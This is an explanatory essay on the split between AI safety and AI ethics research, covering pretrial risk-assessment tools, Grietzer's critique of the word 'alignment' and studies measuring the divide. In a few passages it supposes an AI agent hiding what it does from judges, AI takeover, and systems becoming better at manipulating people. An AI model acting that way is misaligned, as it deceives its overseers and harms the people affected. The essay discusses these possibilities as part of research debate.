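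The best argument for safety research is that some harms are impossible to undo. A court can compensate someone whom a program wrongly refused a loan, and the lender can fix the program. Nobody can repair the damage after an AI system has killed huge numbers of people or escaped human control, so researchers have to learn how to prevent such disasters, which may take many years. So many lives are at stake that even a small chance of disaster would justify a lot of work.

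Ethics researchers can point to people AI has already harmed. These people can describe what happened to them, so researchers can check whether a remedy works. They are often poor or belong to minorities, and few engineers or donors share their experience. An institution that ignores them when a program causes them to lose a job will probably not protect them from a more powerful program later.

Each community also had a standard complaint about the other, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument and the scoping argument. The distraction argument is that a focus on future catastrophe takes talent, money and attention away from present harms. The scoping argument is that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to carry out.

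The distraction argument is strongest where the two causes compete for something scarce, such as lawmakers' time. If a parliament sets aside ten days for AI and spends nine on human extinction, it has one left for all other AI issues. The argument is weaker for money, because a donor who wanted to prevent extinction might otherwise have funded malaria nets rather than research on biased software. The scoping argument is also limited, because a legislature can require a hearing before anyone goes to jail, even though an engineer may not know how to program justice.

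### Eckersley's work on risk scores

Eckersley worked on that question at the Partnership on AI. Many American courts, when deciding whether to jail an accused person before trial, use software that estimates how likely the person is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. A California bill, S.B. 10, would have required courts to use such tools. The bill prompted the Partnership's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, to which 30 to 40 member organisations contributed.

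The report set out ten requirements for the tools and found them largely unmet. Alice Xiang of the Partnership went further in VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI algorithms aren't ready to automate pretrial bail hearings*, saying that no available tool met the minimum requirements.

Many of the problems concern the difference between accuracy and validity. A program is accurate if it predicts what the records contain, but valid only if the records reflect what the court wants to know. Suppose police patrol one district more heavily and so make more arrests there. A program that learns from arrest records will rate the district's residents as riskier, even if they commit no more crimes than anyone else. The program may predict arrests very well, but arrests are a poor measure of who commits crimes.

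Better records would not settle what counts as fair, because there are several defensible definitions and they conflict. In this invented example, a program rates 100 people from each of two districts:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| High risk, not arrested again | 20 | 8 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 10 | 16 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 40 | 64 |

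In both districts, 60 per cent of people with a high rating and 20 per cent of those with a low rating are arrested again, so the ratings mean the same thing. But a defence lawyer could look only at people who are not arrested again. In District A, 20 of those 60 people had a high rating, or 33 per cent, compared with 8 of 72, or 11 per cent, in District B. As long as the districts have different rates of re-arrest and the program makes mistakes, its designers cannot remove this gap and also keep the meaning of both ratings the same across districts.

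Engineers cannot remove this conflict by building a better program, just as they cannot get around the impossibility theorems in Eckersley's 2019 paper. Somebody has to choose, and the people affected have a reason to want a say.

The Partnership's contributors agreed that courts shouldn't detain anyone based on the tools alone. They were more open to using the tools to release people automatically, given how many Americans are in jail. In Fortune's *Law Enforcement Shouldn’t Rely Entirely on A.I* (2019), Eckersley said that if the tools ever had an appropriate use, it "shouldn't be to decide to detain or continue to detain a person". The alternative given in the article is to flag somebody who needs transport to get to court on time.

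Most of the people the Partnership consulted for the report preferred to compare the tools with other reforms that have the same purpose, whereas legislators often compare them with judges. A county might find, for instance, that text-message reminders get more people to court than the tools do, and for less money.

On his homepage, Eckersley acknowledged that the group agreed on requirements for such systems but not on whether the systems could ever be appropriate. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation and leading supporter of the tools, endorsed these principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), while continuing to promote validated risk assessments. Such broad agreement is useful, but the requirements may change little unless somebody enforces them.

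This was clearly AI ethics, and Eckersley, who led the research, had helped found Giving What We Can a decade earlier. He didn't treat the two interests as separate. When the Partnership on AI hired him, it described part of his research as translating "ethical and safety concerns into mathematical constraints".

### Six problems under one name

In February 2024 the institute published *The problem with the word alignment*, an essay by Grietzer (2024) that drew on internal writings by Tushita Jha (TJ). Peli Grietzer had been a research fellow at the institute and Jha its research director. Grietzer and Jha objected that people in AI use "the alignment problem" for at least six different problems, and each group assumes its own is the central one.

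A court's risk program shows how far apart the six are. The left-hand column follows the essay's list, and the other two show how a court might solve each problem and still have trouble:

| Problem | How the court might solve it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| P1: avoiding a takeover by AI agents | The program only prints a score and cannot act | The score may be wrong |
| P2: making AI's reasoning intelligible | The judge can see that a missed hearing raised the score | The defendant missed it because she was in hospital |
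| P3: making AI good at the task people specify | The program predicts missed hearings accurately | The county jails people who only needed a lift |
| P4: enhancing human agency | The judge makes the decision and the defendant can contest the score | The judge may decide badly |
| P5: teaching AI a human utility function, a formula for what people value | The program learns how the judge weighs liberty against safety | Residents may weigh them differently |
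| P6: achieving good systemic and long-term outcomes | Fewer people are in jail and crime doesn't rise | One defendant may still have an unfair hearing |

Suppose 100 defendants are going to miss their hearings, 70 of them because they can't get to court. Engineers could improve the program until it identified all 100, and the county could then jail them. The program would be doing its task perfectly, but giving 70 of them a bus pass would have been cheaper and kinder.

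Good institutions can likewise leave a technical problem unsolved. A county with fair, careful judges and open hearings might adopt an AI agent that hides what it is doing, and the judges might not notice.

Grietzer mainly criticised what the essay calls the Berkeley Model, after a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. On this view, an advanced AI agent either has human values or is motivated to take over, so teaching it human values would solve all the other problems on the list. Grietzer thought the model was losing influence among technical researchers but still shaped discussions of strategy.

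The model assumes that engineers can work out how to give an AI system goals while others decide which goals it should have. Grietzer replied that some goals may be much easier to teach by one method than by another. For example, developers can easily teach a chatbot to be pleasant by training it on users' ratings, but they will find it harder to teach it to protect a user's independence this way, because any loss of independence may not show for months.

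It is also unclear whether learning people's values is the main difficulty. Grietzer pointed out that we treat our friends well without knowing all their plans. Understanding someone's values doesn't guarantee treating them well either, since a con artist can use that understanding to cheat them. Many AI systems also have no single set of values to correct. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its underlying model, its later training, its instructions and interface, and the habits of its users.

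The last objection came from Eckersley, who had feared that markets would favour powerful profit-seeking AI systems at the public's expense. Grietzer concluded that the future of AI depends on both technical safety and institutional reform. He warned the AI safety community that without good institutions, people may use controllable AI to make present injustices worse, and the AI ethics community that researchers who look only at present harms may miss technical dangers. For instance, teaching a system to understand social situations so that it treats people better might also make it better at manipulating them.

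The essay fits poorly with some of the institute's own language. A year earlier the staff had named one of their three lines of research "sociotechnical alignment", and Eckersley had talked of missing components in the market's objective function. Grietzer doubted that making institutions good means getting people to carry out a utility function chosen in advance, and preferred the "capabilities" approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who judge a society by what its members are actually able to do and be. This approach fits Eckersley's impossibility theorems better than it fits his comments about markets.

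### How readers responded

Commenters on LessWrong took the essay seriously, but several disagreed with it. One thought the broad label was useful, just as "ethics" still tells a listener something even though people who study it might work on anything from organ donation to the meaning of moral language. The reply accepted that the family of problems needs a name and objected only to people talking past each other, citing a workshop at a major machine-learning conference that used "alignment" mostly to mean reliability at a task.

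Another commenter agreed with the diagnosis but complained that the essay offered no better vocabulary, and suggested existing terms for most of the six. The commenter also raised the problem of how society can prevent conflict between the owners of AI systems, even if each system faithfully follows its owner's instructions.

A third asked how avoiding a takeover differed from protecting human agency. The reply described a world in which no hostile machine has seized power and AI systems keep everyone happy, but people have no control over their lives.

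The most serious criticism was that the essay might have misunderstood the Berkeley Model and attacked a weaker version of it. The reply was to ask what the misunderstanding was. The criticism has some merit. Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, proposed machines that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore let people correct them. Such a machine could behave well long before it had fully learned anyone's values, much like Grietzer's considerate friend. The essay is more convincing as a criticism of loose talk about alignment than as an account of what researchers at Berkeley believed.

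On the Effective Altruism Forum, the essay seems to have drawn only an automatic summary, but other writers were making similar complaints. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* separates "aimability", the ability to point an AI system at a goal, from "goalcraft", choosing a good goal. Its author polled Twitter users, who split about evenly over which of these "alignment" meant. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* traces the word to the narrower problem of building an AI system that people can safely trust with power. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* is more sceptical, arguing that much of the work under this name helps companies build a product people will pay for.

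### The divide in 2025 and 2026

Roytburg and Miller have since measured how far apart the two communities are, using co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same side. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

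The separation is real, but some of the results are weaker evidence of it than they seem. The most connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, which makes the contact between them seem fragile. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when the field labels were assigned at random, so nearly all of this concentration comes from how researchers collaborate in general. Of the authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 per cent had used terms from both fields.

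In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an LLM to rate 3,536 AI safety and AI ethics papers on how seriously each engaged with the other field's views and how far it combined them with its own, then checked a sample themselves. The LLM classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 set both fields' concerns side by side without discussing their conflicts, 59 tried to connect them critically, and 32 were confrontational. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers were nearly twice as likely to attempt a critical connection.

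Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring also counts papers that just don't mention them. A paper on the mathematics of fair lending may have no reason to mention an AI takeover. The 95.4 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of specialisation than of hostility.

When the two fields meet, the subject is often values. About a third of the confrontational and connecting papers dealt with moral reasoning or with teaching AI systems what people want, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 connecting papers dealt with defending models against deliberate attack.

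LaCroix, who published at a leading ethics conference in 2026, connects the two fields by taking up the safety community's term "alignment" but asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. In predictive policing, a program that learns from past arrests may keep sending officers to the same streets. This bad objective stays in place because the residents of those streets have the least access to the means of correcting it.

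The two communities now share some institutions, including the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Roytburg and Miller welcomed the association but noted that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Public debate has also grown well beyond the two communities that the AI Objectives Institute set out to stand between in 2021. McQue (2026) described the debate in a September NPR article, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, as a range of competing voices rather than a clash between two sides. The article's illustration includes Gebru, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the White House adviser David Sacks and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

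### Where the institute belongs

The institute's stated purpose puts it closest to AI safety. Its 2023 strategy was to lower existential risk through better governance and leave technical alignment to others. In the same post, it wrote that useful work on present-day AI had a "natural continuity" with making advanced AI go well, but admitted that the relationship could be complex.

Turan, however, expected AI to fail in less exotic ways than some safety researchers did. Turan said AI failures "won't look like nanobots", the microscopic machines that a superintelligent system uses to kill everyone in some well-known scenarios. This brought Turan closer to ethics researchers on what a failure might look like, but not necessarily on how bad it could be. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Turan helped write, describes a disaster for humanity that happens through ordinary companies and governments.

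The institute's daily work looks more like civic technology. The strategy post proposed using Talk to the City to make union decisions, learn what people in refugee camps need, and discuss forecasts about AI. The institute's later partners included vTaiwan, Silent Cry and the POPVOX Foundation. By 2024 it was spending most of its programme budget on Talk to the City. Nearly all of the tool's best-documented uses would have made just as much sense without any worry about catastrophe. The main exception is Recursive Public, which asked people how to govern AI.

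Still, the institute was more than a civic technology group with AI safety funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provided only a minority of its later income, and its staff kept working on subjects that a maker of consultation software could ignore, such as how LLMs represent moral values.

The institute connected the two fields' problems, but there is much less evidence that it connected their researchers. Grietzer's essay treats catastrophic and present harms as parts of one problem, and Recursive Public applied public participation, a method that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only in the ethics papers they reviewed, to the behaviour of advanced AI. However, civic technologists in Taiwan and Michigan were not the people arguing with safety researchers at conferences, and the institute made its case mostly on forums that safety researchers read.

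The published criticism is lopsided in the same way, with nearly all of it coming from people in or near the safety community. Mowshowitz attacked the institute's politics, readers of the Alignment Newsletter doubted that lessons from markets would apply to AI, and commenters on LessWrong disputed Grietzer's account of alignment. Ethics researchers seem to have published almost nothing about the institute, more likely because few of them noticed such a small group than because they approved of its work.

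They could have accused Recursive Public of "participation-washing". Mona Sloane and colleagues had warned in 2020 of this practice, in which organisations collect people's views to look responsible while keeping the decisions for themselves. Recursive Public is open to that charge because OpenAI paid for it and had not agreed to act on the results.

A joint project could interest both communities. The institute might ask former prisoners which mistakes by a court's risk-assessment program had harmed them most. Ethics researchers could check whether the program still made those mistakes, and safety researchers could test whether a more capable AI system would hide those mistakes from the judge.
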